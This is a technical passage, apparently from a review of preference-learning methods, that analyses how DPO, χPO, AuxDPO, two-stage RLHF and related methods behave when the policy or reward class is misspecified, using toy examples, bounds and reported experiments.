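Let A, B and C now be worth 1, 6 and 0, and let the reference policy give them probabilities 0.475, 0.05 and 0.475. The policies in the class are proportional to π_ref · exp(θs), where s is 1, −1 and 0 for A, B and C. As before, raising θ favours A over B. Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, so A–C comparisons are 9.5 times as common as either A–B or B–C comparisons.

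At θ = 0, the gradient of the average reward is −0.154, so lowering θ raises the average reward. The natural gradient step is βθ = −0.45. DPO instead raises θ. B beats A 99.3 percent of the time and beats C 99.8 percent of the time, so in the same units as before, these pairs push θ down with a total force of 2 × 0.493 + 0.498 = 1.48. The A–C pairs push it up with a force of 9.5 × 0.231 = 2.20. The forces balance at βθ ≈ 0.197.

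The error comes from the flat part of the logistic curve. B's advantage over A is five times A's advantage over C, but B's win rate against A is only about twice as far above one half as A's win rate against C. The average reward depends on the size of a gap, while DPO's loss barely depends on that size once one response almost always wins.

The table shows the resulting policies at β = 1. The win rate is the probability that the policy's response beats an independent response from the reference policy.

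| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.475 | 0.775 | 0.500 |
| DPO | 0.197 | 0.529 | 0.037 | 0.434 | 0.754 | 0.504 |
| χPO | 0.117 | 0.507 | 0.042 | 0.451 | 0.760 | 0.502 |
| Small step the other way | −0.2 | 0.420 | 0.066 | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.498 |
| Regularized optimum in the class | −5.96 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 5.86 | 0.956 |

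DPO lowers the average reward and raises the win rate. The win rate rises because, with pairs sampled from the reference policy, DPO's gradient at the starting point is proportional to the gradient of the win rate. A developer who compared this model's answers with those of the reference policy would see a small improvement. DPO doesn't maximize the win rate either, since the last policy in the table wins 96 percent of the time. That policy predicts the comparisons badly because it can favour B so strongly only by making A much less likely than C, and people prefer A to C.

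Multiplying all the rewards by a constant scales the natural gradient in proportion, but not DPO's fit, which shows how small the reward gaps must be.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Natural gradient, βθ | DPO, βθ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.5, 3, 0 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| 1, 6, 0 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2, 12, 0 | −0.90 | 0.62 |

When the largest gap is 0.6, DPO nearly matches the natural gradient. At a gap of 3, DPO still moves in the right direction, but its step is less than half as long as it should be, and the direction reverses when the largest gap reaches about 3.6. A regression on the numerical rewards, as in REBEL, would give the natural gradient in every row, but it needs a reward function, which comparisons alone don't provide.

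The harm also depends on β. Fitting DPO fixes the product βθ, so a smaller β means a larger θ. The average reward is lowest, at 0.747, when β is about 0.4 to 0.5. When β is below about 0.22, the average reward is higher than the reference policy's, because the gain from moving probability from C to A outweighs the loss of B. As β goes to zero, the policy always answers A and has an average reward of 1. This is better than the reference policy, but the class contains policies with an average reward of almost 6.

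The class in this example fits the true reward very poorly. Its approximation error is 1.79, almost as large as the root-mean-square size of the true reward differences, 1.83. The example therefore leaves open whether slight misspecification can reverse the direction of training, but it shows that drawing pairs from the reference policy doesn't prevent a reversal by itself. The two-prompt example from the discussion of χPO, where one response was slightly better on most prompts and much worse on the rest, fails for the same reason.

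*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proved that DPO can miss the best policy in a restricted class, even with unlimited data and pairs sampled from the reference policy. According to Gopalan and colleagues, the example used in the proof has a symmetric reward and DPO leaves the policy unchanged, so it doesn't show that training can make a model worse. *Understanding the Performance Gap* also shows that, with a suitable way of choosing pairs from the current policy, the gradient of online DPO matches that of the regularized objective up to an error term, which can be large when rewards have a wide range. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind reinforcement learning on the true reward as the scale grew.

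### Why the chi-squared penalty does not change the direction

χPO fails in the same direction as DPO. Near the reference policy its link function has twice the slope of the logarithm, so a small parameter change δ has an implicit reward of 2βψ·δ instead of βψ·δ. The set of available implicit rewards is the same, the loss is the same, and so the projection lands on the same point. χPO reaches it with half the change in parameters.

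For large β, this gives θ ≈ 0.099/β in the example, compared with 0.197/β for DPO. At β = 1, the exact value is 0.117. The average reward falls by 0.015 instead of 0.021.

Huang and colleagues designed the penalty to halve the step for policies that the data cover badly, which is useful when the step is wrong. But the penalty acts on the distance from the reference policy, and distance is not the problem here, since no policy in the second-to-last table has a coverage coefficient much above 1. The misspecified χPO bound allows for a loss of this kind because the approximation error is so large that the bound's floor is far above the losses in the table.

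### AuxDPO adds the missing directions

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method that goes after the direction itself. AuxDPO gives every response in the data an extra number, which they call an auxiliary variable, and adds it to the implicit reward in the DPO loss. Writing a(y) for this number, the predicted log-odds that y beats y′ become

r_π(y) − r_π(y′) + a(y) − a(y′),

where r_π is the implicit reward. Training fits the policy and the auxiliary variables together. The variables absorb the part of the true reward that the policy class can't represent, so that it no longer distorts the policy.

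Without a constraint they would absorb everything, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

the average of a(y)·ψ(y) under the reference policy = 0.

AuxDPO's auxiliary variables must lie in the null space of the matrix whose columns are the gradients ψ(y), each multiplied by the reference probability of its response. This means that they can't contain anything a small change to the policy could have expressed. The residuals of a least-squares fit weighted by the reference policy satisfy the same condition, so the true reward splits into a part ψ·v, with v = F⁻¹g, and a residual that meets the constraint. The two parts sum exactly to the true reward, so the AuxDPO loss reaches its lowest possible value at this split, whatever the pair counts and however large the gaps. The policy parameters then move by F⁻¹g/β, the natural gradient step.

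In the first example, with ten times as many A–C comparisons as the others, AuxDPO gives βθ = −0.5 and an average reward of 1.20 at β = 1. In the second example, AuxDPO gives βθ = −0.45 and an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.775 for the reference policy and 0.754 for DPO.

AuxDPO is guaranteed to find the best policy in the class when β is large enough. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for any error tolerance, the linear approximation is accurate enough above some value of β, which depends on how sharply the log-probabilities of the class curve. In the second example, at β = 10, the best policy in the class has θ = −0.052 and AuxDPO gives −0.045. At β = 1, the best policy has θ = −5.96 and AuxDPO gives −0.45. AuxDPO still moves θ in the right direction, but its average reward is 0.90, when 5.86 is achievable.

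A large β also leaves little to gain. Average reward improves by gᵀF⁻¹g/β, which in this example is about 0.0007 at β = 100. The theorem is therefore accurate only when training hardly changes the model. Developers commonly run DPO with β at or below 0.1, and Gopalan and colleagues don't estimate how large β must be for a language model.

### From the theorem to a training run

The theorem concerns a version of AuxDPO with one auxiliary variable for every possible response. These variables far outnumber the model's parameters, so many settings satisfy the constraint. Training uses only 2n variables, two for each comparison, and a large network has many more parameters than that. Its gradients on 2n distinct responses will usually be linearly independent. The constraint then holds exactly on the sample only if every variable is zero, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO.

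The implementation avoids this by relaxing the constraint. It adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the squared length of the average of a(y)·ψ(y). For large models, it computes this average batch by batch. It also includes a small term that keeps the variables away from zero. For models with few trainable parameters, it can instead compute the null space and search inside it. The relaxed method may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

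The constraint needs an average weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, but the implementation averages over the responses in the data instead. This is accurate only if those responses came from the reference policy, which is not true of a data set built from multiple-choice options or other models' answers.

### The AuxDPO experiments

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and tested them on two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They made preference pairs from these questions by matching the correct answer with an incorrect one. In the in-domain setting, they trained on 80 percent of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the transfer setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general preference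 data set, and tested on the benchmark.

A model scores a point when it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model.

| Model | Benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Transfer: DPO | Transfer: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
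| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beats DPO in all twelve comparisons, and its lead on RewardBench 2 is much larger in the transfer setting. The experiments also include the variants IPO, which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, which adds a term to keep the probability of preferred responses high. IPO does better than AuxDPO in one case, the transfer test of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro.

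This measure is close to what the loss optimizes. In a more informative test, Llama 3.1 8B generates answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The untrained model gets 25.4 percent right. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO reaches 27.1 percent and AuxDPO 39.3 percent. DPO scores below the untrained model in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including law and history, while AuxDPO improves on it in all ten. When trained on MMLU-Pro itself instead, DPO reaches 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0 percent.

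The experiment most relevant to misspecification varies how much of the network can change. Gopalan and colleagues unfroze the last 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a small low-rank correction to it. They repeated each run with 20 random seeds. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, and they report that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO in the most restricted runs. We would expect this if misspecification were limiting DPO's performance.

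This evidence is not conclusive because the approximation error is unknown, as it was in the χPO summarization experiment. The auxiliary variables might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels that the policy would otherwise fit. The results come from the method's developers, who chose λ from four values by accuracy on the same two benchmarks. A useful further test would check whether the trained policy moves closer to the regularized optimum of a known reward as the policy class shrinks.

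### AuxDPO is not pessimistic

AuxDPO does not lower the estimated value of a policy that the data cover poorly. It keeps DPO's KL penalty for deviating from the reference policy. Its guarantee assumes unlimited data, so the guarantee contains no coverage coefficient or statistical error term.

With finite data, the auxiliary variables can make overoptimization more likely because they let the fitted reward match noise in the sample. In the second example, 1,000 comparisons include about 95 between B and another response, and there is a 65 percent chance that B wins them all. The best exact fit then gives B an infinite reward, and θ goes to minus infinity. This is harmless here because B is the best response. But a poor response that appears in two comparisons and wins both would also get an infinite reward, and the method would push the policy towards it. DPO's restricted class limits how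 far two chance wins can move the policy, and χPO's penalty limits it further. The implementation prevents infinite values by capping each auxiliary variable, but it uses the same cap for common and rare responses, regardless of how much data there is on each.

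## Does misspecification hurt direct methods more than training with a separate reward model?

Two-stage training, the older alternative to DPO, first fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. It then searches the policy class for the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reward class and the policy class can both be misspecified, whereas DPO has only a policy class.

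Two papers reach different but compatible conclusions because they study different kinds of misspecification. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* considers a reward class that does not contain the true reward, and concludes that this adds a fixed error to two-stage training, which DPO can remove by tuning. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers a policy class that does not contain the optimal policy, and proves that DPO can miss the best policy in the class when two-stage training finds it.

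### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* studies rewards that are linear in known features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalization. Let ε_lin be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the linear reward closest to r*. Unlike ε_app, ε_lin is a maximum instead of an average, and it describes the reward class instead of the policy class.

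The paper bounds G, the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. Leaving out coverage factors, the bounds are

two-stage training: G ≤ D + order √(d_R/n) + 2ε_lin

DPO: G ≤ D + order d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε_lin, order β·KL(π_θ* ‖ π_β) }.

Here d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features, and π_θ* is the best log-linear policy. D is the part of the gap that comes from optimizing the regularized objective instead of average reward. It is at most β times the KL divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the reference policy.

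More data shrinks the middle term in both bounds, but the two-stage bound still contains 2ε_lin at every β. For DPO, the paper suggests β proportional to 1/√n, which also shrinks the last term if the KL divergence stays bounded. Two-stage training can also remove D by setting β to zero, but DPO cannot because β is in the denominator of its statistical term.

### What the KL term measures

Write J_β(π) for the regularized objective, J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The derivation of DPO used the fact that, for a single prompt, J_β(π) equals β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β). To prove it, write the true reward as β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z, average it under π and subtract the penalty, which cancels π_ref. At π = π_β the divergence is zero, so

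J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

The KL term in the DPO bound is therefore the loss of π_θ* in the regularized objective, and G − D is DPO's loss in the same objective. With unlimited data, the theorem bounds DPO's regularized loss by a constant times the loss of the best log-linear policy.

The term β·KL(π ‖ π_β) need not vanish as β falls, because π_β also changes with β. For a fixed policy π, β log Z approaches the highest reward, so the term approaches the highest reward minus J(π). Suppose two equally likely responses have rewards 1 and 0, and π gives the better one probability 0.9. At β = 0.1, the divergence is 0.67 and the term is 0.067. At β = 0.01, the divergence is 9.7 and the term is 0.097, close to its limit of 0.1.

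A bounded divergence is thus a strong assumption, because it requires the class to contain, for every small β, a policy whose shortfall is proportional to β. The toy class with the same log-odds on two prompts has policies arbitrarily close to the best rule, so the term vanishes there as β goes to zero. The log-linear class in the paper limits the length of its parameter vector to B, which keeps the log-odds between two responses within 2B of zero. If B is 1, no policy can give the better of two responses more than 88 percent probability, and the term in the example approaches a limit of at least 0.12 as β goes to zero.

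### The theorem's conditions and the three-response example

Even if the class contains a good policy, DPO might not find it, because with unlimited data it picks the policy that best predicts the comparisons. The three-response example in which A and C are compared ten times as often as any other pair is a useful test. Halving its rewards gives A, B and C rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, which are within the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem requires.

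Most of the theorem's conditions hold. The policy class contains the reference policy, at θ = 0. If the reward class is linear in the same scores as the policies, plus a constant, the policy features can express every linear reward. The closest linear reward is off by 0.375, so 2ε_lin is 0.75. The theorem also permits unequal pair counts.

The example doesn't refute the theorem because it violates one of the theorem's conditions. The part of the paper containing the theorem assumes that the log-linear class includes π_β. In the example, π_β favours both A and B over C, but the class can raise only one of them relative to C.

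If the condition holds, π_θ* and π_β are the same policy and the KL term is zero at every β. DPO then has no approximation error for tuning to remove, and the theorem covers the case where the policy class is realizable but the reward class is misspecified. In the paper's discussion, however, π_θ* is the "best loglinear fit" to the optimum, which suggests the two can differ.

On that broader reading, the KL term would not be a valid bound for DPO. At β = 0.05, the best policy in the class almost always answers B, and its regularized loss is about two millionths. DPO almost always answers A and loses 0.50. No fixed multiple of the best policy's loss can bound DPO's loss for all β, because the ratio between them grows without limit as β falls. DPO's loss is still below 2ε_lin.

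The term 2ε_lin also needs some care. It is the natural price of optimizing the linear reward closest to the truth, but maximum likelihood can choose a different one. Let A, B and C be worth 1/6, 1 and 0, and let A–C comparisons be 30 times as common as those of any other pair. Both methods then learn to favour A. As β goes to zero they lose 0.83. A linear reward in this class puts C halfway between A and B, and the paper also requires it to stay between 0 and 1. The closest such reward is 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, which is off by at most 1/3, so 2ε_lin is only 0.67. (This is no counterexample either. In its full form, the paper's bound for two-stage training has a regularization term that stays positive when comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined, as they do here, and that term is large enough to cover the difference.)

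### Which class lacks the truth

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers unlimited data, draws pairs from the reference policy and measures the regularized objective J_β. It compares two-stage training with ordinary DPO and with online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy.

| Class that lacks the truth | Two-stage training and offline DPO | Online DPO |
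|---|---|---|
| Neither | Equal | Same optimum |
| Policy class only | Two-stage training is never worse and can be better | Can fail to close the gap |
| Reward class only | DPO is never worse and can be better | Nothing left to gain |
| Both, and they express the same rewards | Equal | Can beat both |
| Both, and one can express more | Either can win | No general ranking |

Two-stage training returns the best policy in the class for its learned reward, and DPO returns the best policy for its implicit reward. Which method does better therefore depends on which reward leads to a better policy, and this explains most of the results in the table.

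**Only the policy class is wrong.** Two-stage training learns the true reward and then, by definition, finds the best policy in the class. The counterexample for DPO uses the same class as the three-response example, where raising A's probability relative to C's lowers B's relative to C's by the same factor. The reference policy is uniform, A and B both have reward r, and C has reward 0. A's wins over C raise θ and B's wins over C lower it by the same amount, so DPO leaves the policy uniform for any r and β. Two-stage training can avoid C by concentrating probability on either A or B.

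It does so only if r is greater than 3β. Below that point the penalty outweighs the gain, so two-stage training also stays at the uniform policy and the methods tie. This agrees with the earlier finding that DPO takes the same step as the regularized objective near the reference policy when reward gaps are small.

Online sampling doesn't help in this class. PILAF, the sampler used in the paper, draws pairs from the current policy but oversamples those with lopsided predicted win rates, to offset the flat part of the logistic curve. With r = 12, β = 1 and θ limited to the range from −2 to 2, online DPO still returns to the uniform policy from either side. The uniform policy has a regularized value of 8, compared with 9.9 for two-stage training. The calculation requires only that a win rate be below 1, so a different r would not change where online DPO ends up.

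**Only the reward class is wrong.** The policy class contains every policy, but the same restriction now applies to the rewards, so C's learned reward must be halfway between A's and B's. The reward model gives all three responses the same reward, and the second stage therefore returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimum. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the regularized value is 0.67 for two-stage training and 0.96 for DPO.

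Suppose the policy class and the reward class are both misspecified. If the reward class is exactly the set of implicit rewards of the policy class, offline DPO and training with a separate reward model solve the same fitting problem and end with the same policy. Online DPO can then do better. Let A, B and C have rewards 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and the same limits on θ. Offline DPO stops at θ ≈ 0.76 because B's wins over C keep A's probability low. Online DPO samples B less often as A's probability rises, so those comparisons lose influence and θ reaches 2. The regularized value is 20.3, compared with 15.6 offline.

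If the reward class can express more than the policy class, or the reverse, a reward that fits the comparisons worse can give the better policy. In one construction, A and B are again worth 1 and C is worth 0, with β = 0.1. The reward class contains a single function, which correctly ranks A above C but wrongly ranks C above B. DPO predicts the comparisons better but stays at the uniform policy, with a value of 0.667. Two-stage training moves towards A and reaches 0.729.

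### The GPT-2 experiments

The paper also tests these rankings on the GPT-2 model from its reward-scale experiments, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. It restricts the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer of the reward model. With a restricted policy and the true reward, two-stage training did better than DPO. With a restricted reward model, DPO did better, whether or not the policy was restricted. The paper plots these results over three random seeds without listing scores.

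These runs used online DPO, so they are weaker evidence about offline DPO than they seem. DPO also received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for its own samples, while the restricted reward model learned from a fixed data set. Part of DPO's lead over that reward model may therefore come from better information rather than the size of the class.

The restricted policy class is probably the more relevant case for language models. The paper's reason is that a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest is written. Suppose the reference policy starts with H or L equally often, then writes a good ending 90 percent of the time after H and 10 percent after L. Good endings are worth 1 and bad ones 0. A reward model only needs to recognize the ending. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy must also multiply the odds of H over L by 4.1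 relative to the reference policy, and this number depends on both the reward and how often the reference policy writes a good ending after each start. The policy's target is therefore harder to represent with a network of the same size. However, developers do not always use the same size for both. The paper cites a system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, where the reward class could well be the weaker one.

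The same difference can make DPO need more data than training with a separate reward model, even when both classes are well specified. In the paper's example, a task with two-token responses, part of the reward depends on only k of d features, while the corresponding policy parameters depend on all of them. With n comparisons, the squared reward error is of order k log d/n for a reward model fitted by searching over all sets of k features, and at least of order d/n for any DPO estimator. For d = 1,000, k = 50 and a million comparisons, these rates are about 0.0003 and 0.001, with constants set to one.

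The theorem doesn't establish an advantage for a reward model that a computer can fit efficiently. The paper's bound for that version is of order √(k log d/n), or 0.019 in the example. The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², and at such sample sizes √(k log d/n) is larger than d/n.

### What separates the two papers

The main difference is whether the reward class or the policy class is misspecified. Under its stated assumption, the theorem in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* covers a misspecified reward class and a correct policy class, and in that case both papers favour DPO. Neither paper shows that DPO tolerates a misspecified policy class better than two-stage training with a correct reward does.

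The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher, since one paper measures average reward and the other subtracts the KL penalty. In one construction from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, answers A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0, β is 0.1, and every policy in the class has θ of at least 10. The reward class includes a function that doubles the true rewards, and maximum likelihood selects it. Two-stage training therefore overshoots to θ ≈ 20, while DPO stops at 10. With the KL penalty subtracted, DPO scores about 5 millionths higher. On average reward, two-stage training scores about 45 millionths higher because it almost never answers C. The example proves that either method can win, but the difference is far too small to matter in practice.

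The size of β matters for a similar reason. The first paper lets β shrink as the data grow, so the methods move further from the reference policy. The second fixes β, and in its symmetric example the methods differ only when β is below r/3. One paper also draws its pairs from the reference policy, while the other accepts any pairs and accounts for them through coverage factors. When the reward class is misspecified, a separate reward model depends on the pair counts just as DPO does, because it fits the same likelihood.

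### What carries over to pessimistic methods

Both papers analyse the KL penalty, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* states that it does not try to mitigate poor coverage. Some of the comparison extends to χPO, because every policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward under the mixed chi-squared penalty. So if a reward class consists of χPO's implicit rewards, two-stage training with the same likelihood and penalty returns χPO's policy. A separate reward model can help or hurt only if its class is different.

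The counterexample for DPO only partly extends to χPO. When A and B both have reward 1 and C has reward 0, χPO moves away from the uniform policy if β is below about 0.077. Its link function includes the probability ratio as well as the logarithm, so as θ moves away from zero in either direction, the average implicit reward of A and B rises above that of C, whereas DPO's logarithm keeps the two equal. At β = 0.05, the average reward is 0.67 for DPO, 0.82 for χPO and nearly 1 for two-stage training with either penalty. The restricted policy class still lowers χPO's reward, but by less than it lowers DPO's in this example.

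### Two-stage training with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' theorem for χ²-RLHF, the pessimistic two-stage method in their appendix, assumes realizability for both the reward class and the policy class. The policy class assumption is unnecessary when the comparison policy is in that class.

Let Ĵ(π) be the learned reward of π minus the smoothed chi-squared penalty, and suppose π* is in Π. The second stage searches Π for the highest value of Ĵ, so

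Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε_opt,

where ε_opt is the error of the search. χPO needed the self-optimality lemma for the corresponding inequality. The rest of the argument is the same as for χPO. With e for the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences, it gives, up to constants,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e·√(C^π*) + β·C^π* + e²/β + ε_opt + R_max·√(log|Π|/n_x),

where n_x is the number of unlabelled prompts in the second stage. No step requires Π to contain the regularized optimum. This version is a reading of the argument and not a published theorem. The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers all comparison policies, including those outside Π, and for those some assumption about the policy class is unavoidable. A class whose policies are all poor cannot compete with a good policy that it lacks.

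In χPO, the policy class also determines the available rewards, so e increases when the optimal policy is missing from that class. In the two-stage method, e depends only on the reward class. If the reward class contains r*, e shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and restricting the policy class leaves no irreducible error when the learned policy is compared with others in that class.

If the reward class is also wrong, e levels off and the bound has the same kind of floor as χPO's, with the reward class's approximation error in place of the policy class's. This error doesn't depend on β, so lowering β can't make the rewards harder to represent. A developer can also reduce it by training a larger reward model, without changing the size of the model that users receive. But pairing a small reward model with a large policy can reverse the advantage, as in the example where the reward model rates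 all three responses equally. The chi-squared penalty then keeps the policy at its starting point, so training is safe but doesn't improve the policy.

The second stage has to solve a harder problem than χPO does, because it must optimize the policy against the learned reward, usually by sampling responses from the model during training. ε_opt measures how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy in Π, and nobody can compute it for a large network. The summarization experiment compared χPO with DPO but not with the two-stage method, so it provides no evidence on whether the weaker assumption about the policy class is worth the extra difficulty.

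## Do guarantees against bad labels, unknown preference models or unknown data sources cover a wrong policy class?

Several recent theorems drop one of the usual assumptions about the data. One method tolerates corrupted labels, another does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, a third allows a wrong preference model, and a fourth does not require knowing which policy generated the responses. Only the method that allows a wrong preference model also formally covers a policy class that lacks the optimal policy, and its bound leaves the loss from misspecification unchanged.

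### Corrupted and private labels

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, keep the link function of χPO and replace its logistic loss with a squared error on win probabilities. If y is 1 when the first response wins and −1 when it loses, training minimizes the sum of

[ 2σ( clip[ βφ(z₁) − βφ(z₂) ] ) − 1 − y ]²,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two responses' probability ratios to the reference policy. The average of y is 2p* − 1, with p* the true win rate, so with unlimited data this loss picks the policy whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in mean square.

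The guarantee covers Huber corruption, in which each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the annotator's true preference, and it doesn't require knowing which labels are bad. An earlier robust version of DPO has a theorem for labels that flip with a known probability. *SquareχPO* notes that this corruption is weaker and essentially equivalent to label privacy, which deliberately adds noise to the labels. Suppose each annotator reports the true label with probability 0.73 and the opposite one otherwise. The average report is then 0.46 times the average true label, and multiplying every report by 2.16 corrects the average but increases the variance. Zhou and colleagues claim the optimal rate with a single-policy guarantee for labels privatized in this way, and the first meaningful guarantee under Huber corruption for reward classes that need not be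 linear.

They find that the order of privacy and corruption matters, and the rescaling may explain why. Suppose annotators tell the truth only 52.5 percent of the time, so the rescaling factor is 20. Labels corrupted before the randomization shift the rescaled average by at most 2α. If an adversary instead replaces the randomized reports, the replacements are also multiplied by 20, and the shift can reach 21α.

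The size of the corruption term is easiest to see with unlimited data. (What follows is a calculation from the loss and not the theorem in the paper.) Without privacy, corruption moves each observed win rate by at most α. If the class contains π_β, some policy is within α of the observed rates, so the fitted policy is too, and its win rates are within 2α of the true ones. Turning win rates into rewards divides by the slope of the sigmoid, which gives a reward error of

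e ≤ 8·cosh²(R_max)·α.

For a reward range of 1 this is 19α. With a well-chosen β, the rest of the χPO proof turns this into a floor of about 3√(C^π*)·e, as it did with the approximation error, so the corruption term grows with the square root of the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The constants are large enough that with one bad label in a hundred and C^π* = 4, the floor is 1.14, which exceeds the largest possible gap.

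### Misspecification as a form of corruption

Suppose the true reward r* is outside the class and r° is the implicit reward of some policy inside it. We could treat r° as the true reward and the labels that disagree with it as corrupted. The class is then realizable by definition, so a theorem about corrupted labels seems to apply.

The first problem is that the corruption rate α can be high. In the toy class with the same log-odds on two prompts, the true win rates are 95 and 73 percent. The best choice of r° predicts 94 percent on both, and 22 percent of the labels still have to count as corrupted. The rate also depends on the worst pair, however rare it is. If a class predicts even odds on a pair where the true win rate is 90 percent, α is at least 0.8, even if the pair hardly affects the approximation error because it almost never occurs.

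The second drawback is that the theorem now bounds the gap in r°, while the gap that matters is in r*. Converting the bound to r* introduces the trained policy's coverage coefficient, C^π̂, as it did for RPO.

It is better not to pretend. The triangle inequality can handle both errors while they are still averages over reference-policy pairs:

e ≤ cosh²(R_max)·(ε_app + 8α).

The chi-squared penalty then handles the trained policy as before. This bound allows a wrong policy class by adding the approximation error directly, and the robustness to bad labels doesn't help. The squared loss looks worse here than the logistic loss, for which the factor in front of ε_app was cosh(R_max). For a reward range of 1, the factor is 2.4 with the squared loss and 1.5 with the logistic loss. For a range of 5, the factors are about 5,500 and 74. The squared loss has the larger factor because a squared error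 on win rates barely changes with reward errors where the sigmoid is flat.

### An unknown link between rewards and preferences

In place of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* assumes only that

P(y beats y′) = Φ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) )

for some unknown increasing function Φ, which statisticians call the link. (This is a different use of the word from the link function of χPO.) The target is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence budget. As in DPO, the true reward is then β times f′(π/π_ref) of the optimal policy plus a shift for each prompt, so if the policy class contains the optimum, some policy π in it satisfies

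P(y beats y′) = Ψ( h(y) − h(y′) ), with h = f′(π/π_ref) and Ψ increasing.

This is a single-index model, in which the preference probability depends only on the difference h(y) − h(y′), called the index. The unknown function Ψ maps the index to that probability and absorbs β.

That last fact relaxes realizability slightly. With a KL penalty, the indices of the optimal policies for different values of β are multiples of one another, so it is enough for the class to contain one of these policies. A final step rescales the learned index to meet the budget. But the rescaled policy may lie outside the class. For language models, the paper's method samples from it only approximately, by mixing the next-token scores of the trained model and the reference policy.

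Without a known link, the data alone must identify the index. They can't do so in the curved toy class, where the log-odds are θ on one prompt and θ² on the other, because any θ between 0 and 1 makes the first prompt's gap larger than the second's, and some increasing link then reproduces both win rates. Three or more responses per prompt help, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, which rules out most distortions of the link. The paper assumes that policies that can't be distinguished under any link are equivalent, and proves that this holds when the comparisons are rich enough.

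Under exact realizability and a stronger form of that condition, one of the paper's methods learns the index with an error of order √(v·log n / n), where v measures the complexity of a reasonably simple class. The error in the policy's probabilities is at most a constant times this. The guarantee has no coverage coefficient, but the constant exists only if every response the reference policy can produce has at least some minimum probability. For long responses, that minimum is vanishingly small. The method relies on the divergence budget to keep the policy near the data and is not pessimistic in the sense of χPO.

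### Pseudo-targets

The single-index model still holds when the policy class lacks the optimum, because preferences still depend on the reward difference through one curve. However, no policy in the class has the right index. According to Section 9.3 of the paper, each method should then be expected to approach its own pseudo-target, the policy that does best on that method's objective with unlimited data.

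The paper has three such objectives. PSPO finds the increasing link that best fits the labels for each policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. OSPO estimates the win rate at each value of the index without requiring that rate to increase with the index, then sets the sign of the index by its correlation with the labels. RSPO maximizes the chance that a comparison the first response won has a higher index than one it lost.

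The earlier three-response example shows how these can differ. A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and raising θ favours A over B. With a free link, only the sign of θ matters, since the budget sets its size, so each method must favour either A or B. The table shows which one each method favours with unlimited data when A–C comparisons are more common than A–B or B–C comparisons.

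| A–C comparisons per A–B or B–C comparison | PSPO | OSPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | A |
| 10 | A | A | A |

The paper measures distance from the optimum using the reference policy's weights, and by that measure the policy favouring B is closer in every row. At a ratio of 5, two of the three methods choose the more distant policy, and at 10 all three do. The true link in this example is logistic, so a wrong link did not cause these choices.

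This is why the paper requires more than a small approximation error. Besides requiring that an objective worsen in proportion to the distance from the optimum, it lists two things a full theory would need. First, each pseudo-target must be unique, or the theory must control the whole set of them, because a flat objective can have several maximizers that are far apart. Second, each objective needs a proven oracle inequality that adds the approximation term to the statistical rate. The earlier calculation for χPO's clipped logistic loss gave both the proportionality and the inequality, but it relied on knowing the link.

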